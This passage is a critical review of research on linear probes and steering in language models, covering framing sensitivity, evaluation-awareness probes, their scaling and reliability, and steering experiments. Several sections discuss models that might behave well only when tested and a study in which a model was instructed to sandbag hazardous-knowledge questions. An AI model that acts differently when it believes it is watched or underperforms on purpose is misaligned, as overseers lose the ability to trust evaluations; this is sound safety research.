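As Konrad and colleagues say, the two models they compare differ only in instruction tuning, but in Gemma 3 that step includes several kinds of training. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* describes distillation, in which the model learns to imitate the output of a large, already tuned teacher, followed by reinforcement learning. The rewards came from reward models trained on human feedback, from running code and from checking answers to maths problems. The developers also used supervised fine-tuning and RLHF for safety. The report's account of this training doesn't mention DPO.

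Any of these could have produced the shift. Distillation might have taught the model to answer questions with verdicts, which would be enough to make the Yes/No gap vary with the story. It might also have passed on the effects of any preference tuning the teacher model had received. The authors tried to track the change during their own fine-tuning run, but a software problem stopped them and they left it out.

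Their list of models marks only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as tuned with DPO, and they didn't compare it with an earlier checkpoint. The labels are also coarse. The four Qwen models are listed as SFT plus reinforcement learning, but the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes two reinforcement-learning stages after SFT. One is offline and, like DPO, learns from examples prepared in advance. The other is online and uses a reward model. The ten-model replication therefore can't separate the effect of DPO from that of other methods.

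There is some reason to suspect the earlier steps. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* examined 13 open models and found that a subspace for moral endorsement could be recovered in base models and changed shape during SFT rather than later preference learning. Endorsement differs from framing, but the two are hard to tell apart in the 100 dilemmas.

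## How far probes transfer to framings worded differently

Konrad and colleagues did not test whether their Gemma probes would detect a sympathetic account told in an unfamiliar style. Several groups have tested this for other framings, most often prompts that present a task as an evaluation or as ordinary use. Probes usually do worse on the new wordings, and sometimes misclassify almost every new prompt.

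### How a probe can score 99% and still fail

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Viliana Devbunova separated whether a prompt is a test from how it is formatted. The two usually go together, because prompts from benchmarks, the standard test sets for language models, tend to be multiple-choice questions or set problems, while real users write freely. Devbunova assembled four sets of prompts, so that tests and ordinary requests each came in both formats. The benchmark-style tests came from three well-known benchmarks, and the free-form requests came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with chatbots. A language model rewrote ShareGPT requests as benchmark questions to produce ordinary requests in benchmark format. The opening lines of dialogues from another benchmark, MuTual, served as the free-form tests.

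The probes were logistic regressions on the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One was trained only on the two usual combinations and the other on all four. The table shows how many prompts each probe classified as tests at layer 24.

| Probe trained on | Benchmark-style tests | Free-form tests | Free-form requests | Requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
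| The two usual sets | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four sets | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

An example with two activation entries, one for format and one for purpose, shows how this happens. Suppose the first entry averages +3 in benchmark format and −3 in free format, while the second averages +2 in a test and −2 in ordinary use. Each entry also has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.

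1. The usual training set has tests around $(3,2)$ and requests around $(-3,-2)$. Both entries distinguish the two groups, and nothing in the data indicates which of them the label is about.
2. With equal scatter, logistic regression weights each entry by the gap between the group means, so the weights are proportional to $(3,2)$. Format gets more weight only because it differs more. The probe classifies over 99.9% of such prompts correctly.
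3. A request rewritten as a benchmark question sits around $(3,-2)$. Its average score is $3\times3-2\times2=5$, on the "test" side of zero. The score's standard deviation is $\sqrt{13}\approx3.6$, so the probe calls about 92% of these requests tests.
4. A free-form test sits around $(-3,2)$ and scores −5 on average, so the probe misses about 92% of them.

Training on all four combinations removes the link between format and label. The probe then puts no weight on format and reaches 97.7% using purpose alone. A probe can therefore fail as in steps 3 and 4 even when the model represents a prompt's purpose very clearly. The failing probe's AUROC on the two unusual groups is 0.025, far below chance, because it ranks almost every rewritten request above almost every free-form test.

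Devbunova's figures follow this pattern, but the second probe's success is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks. The probe was trained on 80% of the prompts from all four sets and tested on the remaining 20%, so none of the test prompts came from a new source. The opening line of a MuTual dialogue also contains little that would identify it as a test. The first probe's 0% on those lines is therefore arguably correct, and the second probe's 100% may only mean that it can distinguish MuTual from ShareGPT.

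The 94.5% on rewritten requests is the stronger result, and Devbunova traced it to layout. When requests were rewritten in a formal academic tone but kept their layout, the probe classified about 0% of them as tests. The rewriting model had also sometimes filled in an answer, which benchmark questions don't include. Removing those answers raised the share of rewritten requests classified as tests from 55–70% to about 94%.

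Probes for moral framing have a similar problem. *Rule vs. Consequence* reports that its probe scored at least 0.90 on three of four held-out sources of questions, but only 0.594 on questions rewritten to avoid the training templates. Two classifiers that used only word frequencies fell from 1.000 to 0.500 and 0.438, and a hand-written list of keywords scored 0.750 on the same questions. The paper concludes that the probe generalises beyond the word statistics of its templates, but the rewritten set may contain as few as 32 questions, since all four scores on it are multiples of 1/32. If so, the probe got 19 right, which is well within the range of guessing.

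*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found the same weakness in probes for harmful requests. The probes clearly beat word-based classifiers on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but they lost much of that advantage on an independent set, where they flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful.

### Mental-health prompts in six framings

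Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui (2026) held out whole framings in *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*. They wrote 653 mildly worrying messages, each in a base version and five framed versions, with no explicit crisis or request for a diagnosis. Their example of a base version begins "I've been feeling emotionally unsettled lately". They generated replies with seven instruction-tuned models: Qwen at 0.5B and 1.5B, Gemma at 2B and 9B, Mistral-7B, Phi-3.5 and Phi-4-mini.

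The authors sorted the replies into four categories, from disengaged to almost diagnostic, then reduced these to a choice between restrained support and reading extra meaning into the message. The last column below shows their regression coefficients converted to odds.

| Framing | Change to the example message | Odds of an interpretive reply, relative to base |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Turns it into a clinical note about a patient | × 6.1 |
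| Epistemic | Adds that the writer is trying to understand why | × 3.1 |
| Role (advisory) | Opens with a wish for psychologically informed guidance | × 2.8 |
| Liability | Adds a worry about relationships and daily functioning | × 2.2 |
| Institutional | Opens with "In a mental health support setting" | × 1.03 (p = 0.53) |

The effect on single models could be large. Gemma-9B gave interpretive replies to 35% of the base messages and 96% of the documentation versions. But some of these versions differ in content as well as framing, as the moral dilemmas did. The clinical note has a different author, the liability version reports an additional concern, and a request for psychologically informed guidance is partly a request for interpretation. The institutional version, which changes the least, had no detectable effect.

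Bedoui and colleagues trained their probes to predict the type of reply, not the framing. In the test relevant to transfer, they trained each probe on five of the six conditions and used it to classify replies to the sixth. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two types of reply, for which chance is 0.5. Plain accuracy would be misleading, since always guessing "interpretive" would be right for 96% of Gemma-9B's documentation replies. Balanced accuracy was between about 0.72 and 0.83 across the seven models. The researchers say this is lower than under the standard split, which mixes all six conditions, but they give no figures for the standard probes, so the size of the drop is unknown.

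In one control, probes trained on shuffled labels reached 0.50 to 0.52, which rules out simple overfitting. In the other, a classifier using only the words and word pairs in the prompt reached 0.89 to 0.94, well above the held-out probes. The authors still argue that the probes' success on an unseen framing can't come entirely from matching words, but they don't report the word classifier's score on an unseen framing, which they would need for comparison. If that score fell to chance, as it did for the word-based classifiers in *Rule vs. Consequence*, the activations would contain something that the words alone don't supply.

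Even a probe that transfers to new framings might not be detecting a representation of framing. The activations come from the last token of the finished reply, so the probe can identify an interpretive reply from the reply's own text. A new framing of the prompt would barely affect this, so the probe could transfer well even in a model with no general representation of framing. Taking the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, would avoid the problem.

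The same 653 concerns may also appear in both the training data and the held-out test data, in different framings. The standard cross-validation kept all versions of a concern together, but the description of the held-out test doesn't mention doing this. A probe could then score well by encoding which concerns tend to get interpretive replies.

The reply type was easiest to predict from the middle layers in Gemma-2B and from the later layers in Phi-3.5, while scores for the two Qwen models varied little with depth. These scores by depth range from 0.52 to 0.69, lower than every headline score. The paper doesn't explain the gap, but it may arise because the headline scores come from each model's best layer and the scores by depth are averages over groups of layers.

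In a steering test with 50 prompts per model, subtracting the direction that separates interpretive from restrained replies made interpretive replies less common in several models, especially Mistral-7B and Qwen-1.5B. This happened at moderate steering strengths, and higher strengths partly reversed it. Because the direction comes from the replies, the result is evidence about controlling reply style rather than about framing.

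### Telling a test from ordinary use

Many researchers have probed whether models distinguish tests from real use, because a model that could do so might behave well only when tested. Some fine-tune a model to make this distinction, so that they know what a probe should find. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, reported that linear probes can separate test prompts from real-use prompts in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

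The preferred probe was built from questions such as whether the model is aware that it is undergoing an evaluation. Each question appeared once with "Yes" as the chosen answer and once with "No", and the probe's direction was the difference between the mean activations at the answer token. A new prompt's score was the average projection of its token activations onto this direction. The test set was 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), half labelled as testing and half as deployment. The probe's AUROC was 0.816 at layer 23, compared with 0.517 for a random direction, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. Across six such training sets, the AUROC at the best layer ranged from 0.642 to 0.829.

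These scores do involve transfer, because the training questions look nothing like most of the test prompts. However, each probe's reported AUROC on SAD comes from the layer chosen for that same AUROC, whereas the random direction was tested at only one layer. In addition, a classifier in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* labelled the SAD prompts almost perfectly from their words alone. The tests in that set are synthetic multiple-choice questions about the model's situation, and the deployment prompts are real requests. Words such as "choice" and "choices" pointed to a test, while "write" and "message" pointed to ordinary use. Similarly, Nguyen and colleagues noticed that some of the user requests their probe mistook for tests were maths questions that resembled benchmark problems.

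They also applied the probe to four data sets designed to elicit deception, and it classified between 37% and 100% of the prompts as tests. They took this as a sign that models may recognise such evaluations as artificial. Devbunova's two probes classified every prompt from two other safety benchmarks as ordinary use, so the conclusion depends heavily on the probe and the benchmark.

Steering along the probe directions also had little effect. Nguyen and colleagues instructed the model to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering recovered less than 5% of the loss, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%.

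Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, extended the claim to six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They derived their direction from 16 pairs of prompts, which said the model was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. They tested it on real conversations and on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. In every model, the direction reached an AUROC above 0.7 in at least one layer, and random directions didn't match this. This is decent evidence that a direction taken from an explicit statement can separate quite different prompts, although MASK and real conversations differ in many ways besides their purpose.

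AUROC varied across layers. In several layers, especially in the OLMo models, it fell below chance, so the direction ranked tests and conversations the wrong way round. In the 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model, AUROC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and near chance in later layers.

### Does the separation grow with model size?

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied the method of Nguyen and colleagues to 15 instruction-tuned models, from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. It reports that the gap between the best layer's probe score and chance grows with model size, following a power law regular enough to forecast the behaviour of larger models. But the main analysis excludes the Qwen family, whose scores don't rise with size, because the paper says those models may have seen benchmark data in training. This exclusion makes it hard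 to call the trend general. Scores for one model, GPT-OSS-20B, also changed substantially with the template used to format the conversation.

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) included Qwen again and tested more sizes per family. Manek used the same kind of contrast and the same SAD prompts, and also asked each model directly whether a prompt was a test. In the table, depth runs from 0 at the start of the model to 1 at its last layer.

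| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 0.560 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 0.492 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 0.475 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 0.590 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.021 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.031 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.885 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.976 | 0.610 |
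| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.304 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.375 | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 0.515 |

As model size increases, AUROC rises, falls and partly recovers in Qwen and falls throughout in Gemma, so it does not follow a power law. The highest AUROC is from a one-billion-parameter model whose own answers were no better than guessing.

The vocabulary of the test set seems to explain the early-layer result for at least one model, Qwen 2.5 14B. Manek suggests instead that larger models represent the distinction more abstractly, so that it becomes accessible in earlier layers. Qwen 2.5 14B has 48 layers, so a depth of 0.021 is the first layer. Manek took the activations before each layer's attention step, and at the first layer these are the raw embeddings, which depend on each token alone. The direction there can only be a difference between the embeddings of the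 answer tokens, so a prompt's average score is in effect a weighted word count. The AUROC of 0.754 therefore reflects the words in the test prompts.

Size may still affect which cues a model relies on. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six small models to classify prompts as tests or real use and explain why. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, formatting and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the stated reasons. Near 12 billion parameters, they made up about 60%, and most of the other reasons involved recognising a known benchmark or inferring the prompt's purpose. Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge that a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, so these results are only indirect evidence about the activations.

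Probes trained on labelled examples of the task itself do improve smoothly with model size. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained such probes for truth judgement and other tasks on five model families, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and found that error fell with model size along a power law. It measured error as $1-\mathrm{AUROC}$ because AUROC has a ceiling that can make steady progress look like saturation. Irregular scaling is therefore not a general property of probing larger models, and the irregular results for evaluation prompts may come from how researchers construct the direction.

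### One contrast in 36 wordings

Two papers had used much the same method and reached opposite conclusions about size. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Valentin Noël asked whether the wording of the contrast could explain this. Noël wrote six introductions that present a task as a test, for example as part of a certification or a monitored trial, and six that present it as ordinary use. For each of the 36 possible pairs, Noël put identical task texts after both introductions and computed a direction by subtracting the mean activation under the ordinary-use introduction from the mean under the test introduction. The direction therefore also reflects any other differences between the two introductions.

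The study covers ten instruction-tuned models in four families: Qwen2.5 from 0.5B to 7B, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2 at 1B and 3B, and SmolLM2 from 135M to 1.7B. Each direction scores the SAD prompts at every layer, and the model's result is

$$S=\max_\ell\,\big|\mathrm{AUROC}_\ell-0.5\big|$$

where $\ell$ is the layer. This is the usual statistic in the field. It runs from 0 to 0.5, and the absolute value means that a layer with an AUROC of 0.3 counts as much as one with 0.7, so layers that rank the prompts backwards can raise a model's result.

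Noël then correlated $S$ with the logarithm of the parameter count across the four Qwen2.5 models. The three rows below use the same test wording, which describes a trial monitored by human supervisors, and differ only in the deployment wording.

| Deployment wording | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent halfway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
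| A production service answering an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Changing the wording from the private chat to the agent version barely affects the two middle models, but it lowers the 0.5B model's result from 0.242 to 0.170 and raises the 7B model's from 0.188 to 0.217. This reverses the trend with model size. A researcher who used only the agent wording would report that awareness of testing grows with size, while one who used only the private chat wording would report that it shrinks.

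Noise can easily dominate a correlation over four points, so a change of sign is weak evidence by itself. If every trend were random and equally likely to be positive or negative, a given test wording would show both signs across its six deployment wordings with probability $1-2(1/2)^6\approx0.969$. All six test wordings showed both signs, which would happen by chance with probability 0.83. Noël therefore split the SAD prompts into halves and computed the 36 trends separately on each. The two sets of trends correlated at 0.776, or 0.874 after a standard correction for using half the data. The trends are therefore fairly reproducible for a given wording, and differences in wording change them.

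Across all 36 wordings, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative. They ran from −0.99 to +0.94, a range that includes both published results. Two other families also produced both signs, but less evenly. The trend was positive for 67% of the wordings with Qwen3 and 83% with OLMo-2. The OLMo-2 result suggests that size makes some difference in that family, although a single wording would give the wrong sign about one time in six.

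The directions also depend on the wording. Two directions from the same wording but different task texts had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different wordings had an average cosine of 0.375. Noël attributes 27.3% of the variance in the directions to a component common to all wordings, 39.9% to the test wording and 31.5% to the deployment wording. Some pairs among the 36 directions share one of their two introductions, which raises the average cosine. If the contributions add up, two directions with neither introduction in common would have a cosine of about 0.27, an angle of 74 degrees. This is still far above chance in a space with so many dimensions, so there may well be a common representation of being tested, but most of each direction is specific to the wording.

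Truth probes also depend on framing. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on bare statements and separately on statements preceded by an instruction to judge correctness. The cosine similarities between the two sets of directions were mostly low, and the probes trained on bare statements transferred better for arithmetic than for facts.

### How much a meaningless direction scores

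Since the two halves of SAD look so different, even an arbitrary direction will separate them to some extent. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the class means in a space of $d$ dimensions, and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the activations within a class. Along a random unit vector, the squared gap between the means averages $|\delta|^2/d$, and the variance averages $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/d$, where the trace $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance over all dimensions. The dimension cancels in the ratio:

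$$d'^2\approx\frac{|\delta|^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)},\qquad \mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

Here $d'$ is the gap between the classes in standard deviations, and $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The formula predicts an average AUROC of 0.570 for random directions at a single layer, and Noël measured 0.599. Taking the best of several dozen layers raises the AUROC further.

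The appropriate baseline for $S$ is therefore well above zero. To find it, Noël randomly flipped the signs of the paired differences in Manek's contrast questions, which leaves only meaningless directions. These directions gave $S$ values between 70% and 116% of the published ones for four Qwen2.5 models. For the 7B model, the published 0.190 was below the baseline under both prompt formats in Manek's code. The 15-model trend held up better, with its correlation falling only from +0.600 to +0.561 after a correction for choosing the best layer, but Noël couldn't apply the sign-flip test to it.

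All 36 directions are tested on the same SAD prompts, so part of their disagreement may be due to that test set. Directions that differ mainly in how much they respond to format would give different results on SAD but might agree on prompts with matched formats. Noël limits the conclusion to the measurement and makes no claim about whether models represent being tested.

### How many wordings a comparison needs

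Noël uses a reliability formula from psychological testing to estimate how well such scores distinguish models:

$$R=\frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}}+\dfrac{V_{\text{wording}}}{k}+\dfrac{V_{\text{prompts}}}{n}+\dfrac{V_{\text{noise}}}{kn}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of wordings and $n$ is the number of blocks of test prompts. $V_{\text{model}}$ is the variance between models, while $V_{\text{wording}}$ and $V_{\text{prompts}}$ measure how much the differences between models change with the wording and with the test prompts. The last term is residual noise. The conventional standard for $R$ is 0.80, but with one wording and one block of prompts, $R$ is 0.018 for the four Qwen2.5 models. Adding test prompts without limit would raise it only to 0.021, while adding wordings without limit would raise it to 0.541.

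Given the measured differences between these four models, no number of wordings would be enough. About nine would be enough if the models differed as much as their published scores suggest. The OLMo-2 models differ more than these four and would need ten. Each estimate is based on four models and could easily change with more.

An earlier version of the paper also recommended excluding the first and last layers from the maximum, because they behave differently from the rest. Noël had picked this rule after seeing its results, so the expected direction of the effect was fixed before a later test on held-out wordings. The estimated change in reliability ranged from −0.283 to +0.244, and Noël withdrew the advice.

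The remaining recommendations are to vary the test and deployment wordings independently, report the score for every wording, and report the score of a meaningless direction under the same procedure. Noël also asks researchers to state which tokens they average over, how they truncate prompts, and other details that papers usually omit. Across 12 versions of the procedure, all consistent with the published descriptions, such choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the scores, more than any other single factor. At one point in the project, a different line-ending character in the prompt file reversed the sign of a main result.

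## When a framing can be read but does not control the answer

A probe that transfers to new wordings does not show whether the model uses the framing when it answers. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested this with the distinction between paper and realised losses from behavioural economics. An investor whose shares have fallen has a paper loss, which becomes a realised loss when they sell. People tend to take more risk after a paper loss, when they could still win the money back, and less after a realised one.

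Walsh and Barkett wrote matched prompts that present an outcome as either still open or settled, in settings such as finance, casinos, budgets and academic work. Using 756 pairs, they computed a direction at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B, equal to the mean activation for settled outcomes minus the mean for open ones. They then checked how often the settled version of a new pair scored higher along this direction, where chance is 50%.

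| Test pairs | Number of pairs | Settled version higher | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kinds of prompt as in training | 756 | 91.1% | 413 |
| Prompts asking for a wager or investment | 324 | 80.6% | 137 |
| New prompts written by DeepSeek | 28 | 92.9% | 444 |
| New DeepSeek prompts asking for a wager or investment | 12 | 75.0% | 123 |

The score on the training pairs was 89.2%, so overfitting isn't a concern. The last row reflects only 9 correct pairs out of 12, and guessing would do at least that well about 7% of the time. The direction works least well on prompts that ask for a risky choice, which are the ones that matter for steering.

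In the steering test, the model had to name a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk preference from 1 to 5. Walsh and Barkett added multiples of the direction at the last token, with positive multiples pointing towards "settled", and compared each answer with the unsteered answer to the same prompt.

| Strength | Mean change in wager (francs) | Mean change in risk preference | Median changes |
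|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | +11.80 | +0.094 | 0 and 0 |
| +50 | +7.24 | +0.013 | 0 and 0 |
| +75 | +8.21 | −0.025 | 0 and 0 |
| +100 | +15.24 | −0.050 | 0 and 0 |
| +150 | +12.80 | −0.080 | 0 and 0 |

If the direction controlled risk-taking, reversing the steering should have reversed its effect on wagers. Instead, wagers rose at both +50 and −50, by an average of 9.5 francs, which could come from disturbing the model in any direction. The part that depends on the sign, half the difference between the two changes, is only −2.3 francs. Walsh and Barkett give no confidence intervals, but neither number is evidence of useful control.

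They think the direction tracks the meaning of the prompt but isn't connected to whatever sets the number, which may depend more on default answers and figures in the prompt. They also argue that if the steering had merely been too weak, it would still have produced a reversal at −50. This is less convincing, because an effect too small to detect would look like noise whether the steering was positive or negative.

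It is also unclear how much the framing affects Gemma's wagers in the first place. The regressions that show an effect pool 25 models, and even there realised losses raised wagers, the opposite of the human pattern. If the framing barely changes Gemma's wagers, steering along its direction shouldn't change them either. Pairs with a larger gap along the direction did not show larger differences in wager (r = 0.072) or risk preference (r = 0.001).

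Walsh and Barkett's positive control was also weak. They asked the model to label each situation as realised or paper, and it chose "realised" 14.0% of the time without steering, 19.8% at +100 and 12.0% at −100. Both changes were in the expected direction but small. Some of these prompts contained the instruction twice, so they treat the test as diagnostic only. Since steering barely changed the label itself, its failure to change wagers may reflect the limits of this intervention more than how the model chooses a wager.

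### Other directions that failed to steer

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) studied questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia, in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. A probe on Gemma 2 2B separated 50 such questions from 50 about real things with an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 onwards. Yet the model invented answers to about 70% of questions about nonexistent things. Adding the difference-of-means direction, which also separated the two groups perfectly, made the model refuse less often.

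The paper compares the difference-of-means direction with a direction meant to produce refusals, computed by taking the output matrix's vectors for tokens that begin a refusal, such as "No" and "cannot", and subtracting those for tokens that begin an answer, such as "Yes" and "The". Their cosine was −0.06. A second detection direction, built from the output vectors for cautious and confident opening words, had a cosine of 0.12 with the refusal direction. Three other models gave values of up to 0.20, and Gemma 2 2B gave 0.1197 before instruction tuning and 0.1200 after. The paper interprets these values as a stable signature, formed in pretraining, of the gap between detection and control.

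The small positive cosine may have a simpler cause, because the two word lists overlap. "I" counts positively and "The" negatively in both, while "It" has opposite signs. If all token vectors had the same length and were orthogonal, this overlap alone would give

$$\cos=\frac{\tfrac15\cdot\tfrac14\,(1+1-1)}{\sqrt{0.4}\,\sqrt{0.5}}\approx0.11$$

Real token vectors aren't orthogonal, but the shared words still make the agreement across models much less surprising. The match between the base and tuned models shows only that tuning left the relevant parts of the output matrix almost unchanged. The activations did change, since along the detection direction built from words, invented things scored 23.2 units below real ones in the base model and 49.8 units above them in the tuned model.

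Galeone and colleagues also rotated the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. Steering with the result raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for more plausible ones, with one wrong refusal in 55 real questions. This shows that steering can reduce the problem, but not that the rotation helped, because the held-out test didn't include the unrotated direction for comparison. In an earlier test on 20 invented items, every angle from 0 to 90 degrees gave between 80% and 90% refusals.

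A case closer to framing comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*. They gave models the same harmful advice either as documents to consult or as earlier answers to continue. In Gemini 3.1 Pro, the second framing raised the rate of misaligned answers to a broad set of other questions by 30.0 percentage points with financial advice and 31.6 with advice on extreme sports. Gemini's activations aren't public, so the search for a direction used the open model gpt-oss-20B. They computed it at layer 12 of 24 from four groups of prompts:

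$$(\text{harmful, continue}-\text{harmful, neutral})-(\text{safe, continue}-\text{safe, neutral})$$

This contrast isolates the effect of an invitation to continue when the text is harmful. On held-out questions and templates, the contrast along the direction was 24.7 (95% interval 9.7 to 39.7), higher than along any of 100 random directions. It also transferred from finance to sports.

Steering was much less successful. Without it, 20.3% of replies to prompts with harmful text and an instruction to continue were misaligned. Subtracting the direction at three increasing strengths gave rates of 12.5%, 12.5% and 18.8%. Random directions gave between 6% and 22%, while a direction for harmful content gave 6.2% and one for style gave 18.8%. Adding the direction, which should have raised the rate, lowered it to 9.4%. These percentages are consistent with 64 replies per condition, so the drop from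 20.3% to 12.5% would be a difference of five replies, and the test could easily have missed a modest effect. Liu and colleagues do not claim that the direction has a causal role.

Sometimes steering fails because there is no usable direction to steer with. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions and then challenged their answers. Qwen switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 41.8% of cases, and Llama did so in 43.1%. The wording of the challenge affected the two models in opposite ways. Qwen switched more often after a plain "Are you sure?" (49.7%) than after an emotional appeal (37.7%), while Llama switched more often after the emotional appeal (52.4%) than after the plain question (37.8%).

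The study looked for a direction that would predict, from the last token before the second answer, whether the model was about to give way. The preregistered criterion was an AUROC of at least 0.70 on held-out questions that was also more than two standard deviations above the mean for shuffled labels. The best scores were 0.582 for Qwen and 0.548 for Llama. The same procedure scored 1.000 on a positive control, which was to distinguish prompts that contained a challenge from prompts that did not. That control is very easy because the extra text changes the prompt's length and format, so it shows that the procedure works but not that it would detect a subtle signal.

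In a 52-episode pilot, Aamir and Bin Adil had measured an AUROC of 0.814, but they had tested the direction on its own training data. They planned to steer only if the direction met the criterion, and it did not, so they did no steering. If they had steered and seen no effect, the result would have looked like another case of a framing that can be decoded but does not control the answer, even though they had decoded almost nothing.

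### Interventions that changed the answer

Two other experiments had more success. In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen-2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B multiple-choice questions in two framings. One asked for the correct options and the other for the wrong ones, so both depend on the same answer key. They ended each prompt with an extra token that had no learned meaning, then replaced its activation with the one from the other framing of the same question, over layers 11 to 20 in Qwen and 21 to 40 in GLM. They chose these layers because the two framings were easiest to separate there on 50 training questions not used in the test.

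The table shows accuracy before and after the swap on questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, and MedQA, a set of medical questions in Chinese. Overlap is the number of questions answered correctly in both framings divided by the number answered correctly in at least one.

| Model and questions | Accuracy, "choose correct" | Accuracy, "eliminate wrong" | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MMLU | 65.5% → 66.5% | 65.4% → 66.3% | 75.5% → 76.6% |
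| Qwen, MedQA | 77.1% → 80.3% | 74.4% → 77.5% | 78.1% → 81.6% |
| GLM, MMLU | 66.5% → 69.2% | 68.7% → 72.4% | 73.0% → 78.2% |
| GLM, MedQA | 75.9% → 76.8% | 73.5% → 77.9% | 78.7% → 82.5% |

Replacing the activation with zeros or random values disrupted the replies much more, while the same swap at the last ordinary token of the prompt left them almost unchanged. So both the content and the position of the activation matter. When Gao and colleagues moved the extra token to other positions, over 95% of the replies became incoherent or invalid.

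The swap results are good evidence that the activations affect the answer, but they don't fit a simple transfer of framing. For Qwen on MedQA, putting the "eliminate" activation into the "choose" prompt raised accuracy from 77.1% to 80.3%, whereas a simple transfer would have lowered it towards the 74.4% seen with the "eliminate" prompt. In all eight comparisons, accuracy after the swap was higher than under either framing without it.

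One possible explanation is that each activation also contains what the model has worked out about the question, so the swap combines two partly independent attempts. Pooling Qwen's votes from the two unswapped framings gives 80.2% on MedQA, while pooling the votes after both swaps gives 81.6%, so the swap may help beyond the effect of voting. Swapping activations between two wordings of the same framing would help show whether framing contributes to the gain.

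Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, found a single direction that can be used for steering. The framing in this study is the chat template, the markers that format a prompt as turns of a conversation. Maczan asked eight tuned models about themselves with and without the template. Disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" appeared in 53% of replies with the template and 36% without it. Claims of feelings or experiences appeared in 1% of replies with the template and 15% without it.

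For three of the models, Maczan computed a difference-of-means vector for disclaiming at a middle layer. The table shows the rate of disclaimers with twice this vector added or subtracted.

| Model | No template | No template, added | Template | Template, added | Template, subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28% | 50% | 40% | 70% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 53% | 52% | 70% | 25% |
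| Gemma 2 9B | 52% | 75% | 75% | 90% | 65% |

With the template, adding the disclaimer direction raised the rate by 21 points on average, and subtracting it lowered the rate by 15.6. Without the template, adding it raised the rate to at least its level with the template. A random vector of the same length had little effect in Llama and Gemma. In Qwen, the random vector lowered the rate by 25 points, while subtracting the disclaimer direction lowered it by only 10, so for Qwen only the increase from adding the direction is good evidence for it. Maczan has no confirmed explanation for the random vector's effect in Qwen. Testing several random vectors would have shown whether it was a fluke.

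Probes predicted disclaimers with an average AUROC of 0.82 across the eight models, compared with a perfect score for invented entities. The disclaimer direction was harder to decode but worked better for steering.

### What could explain the difference

The directions for paper losses, invented entities and harmful demonstrations come from differences between prompts. They pick up everything that distinguishes those prompts, and much of it may be a correlate that doesn't influence the answer. The disclaimer direction comes from differences in what the model was doing in its replies, so it is more likely to pick up activity that produces the reply.

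Galeone and colleagues' successful case involved Gemma 2 2B, which always wrapped its answer in code-block markers when asked for data in JSON format. They subtracted the output vector for the code marker from the one for an opening brace and added the difference in layers 20 to 25. At sufficient strength, this removed the markers every time, while none of 100 random directions did. But this direction favours the brace over the marker by construction, so adding enough of it late in the model is close to writing the first token by hand. The result therefore doesn't tell us much about properties decoded from the prompt.

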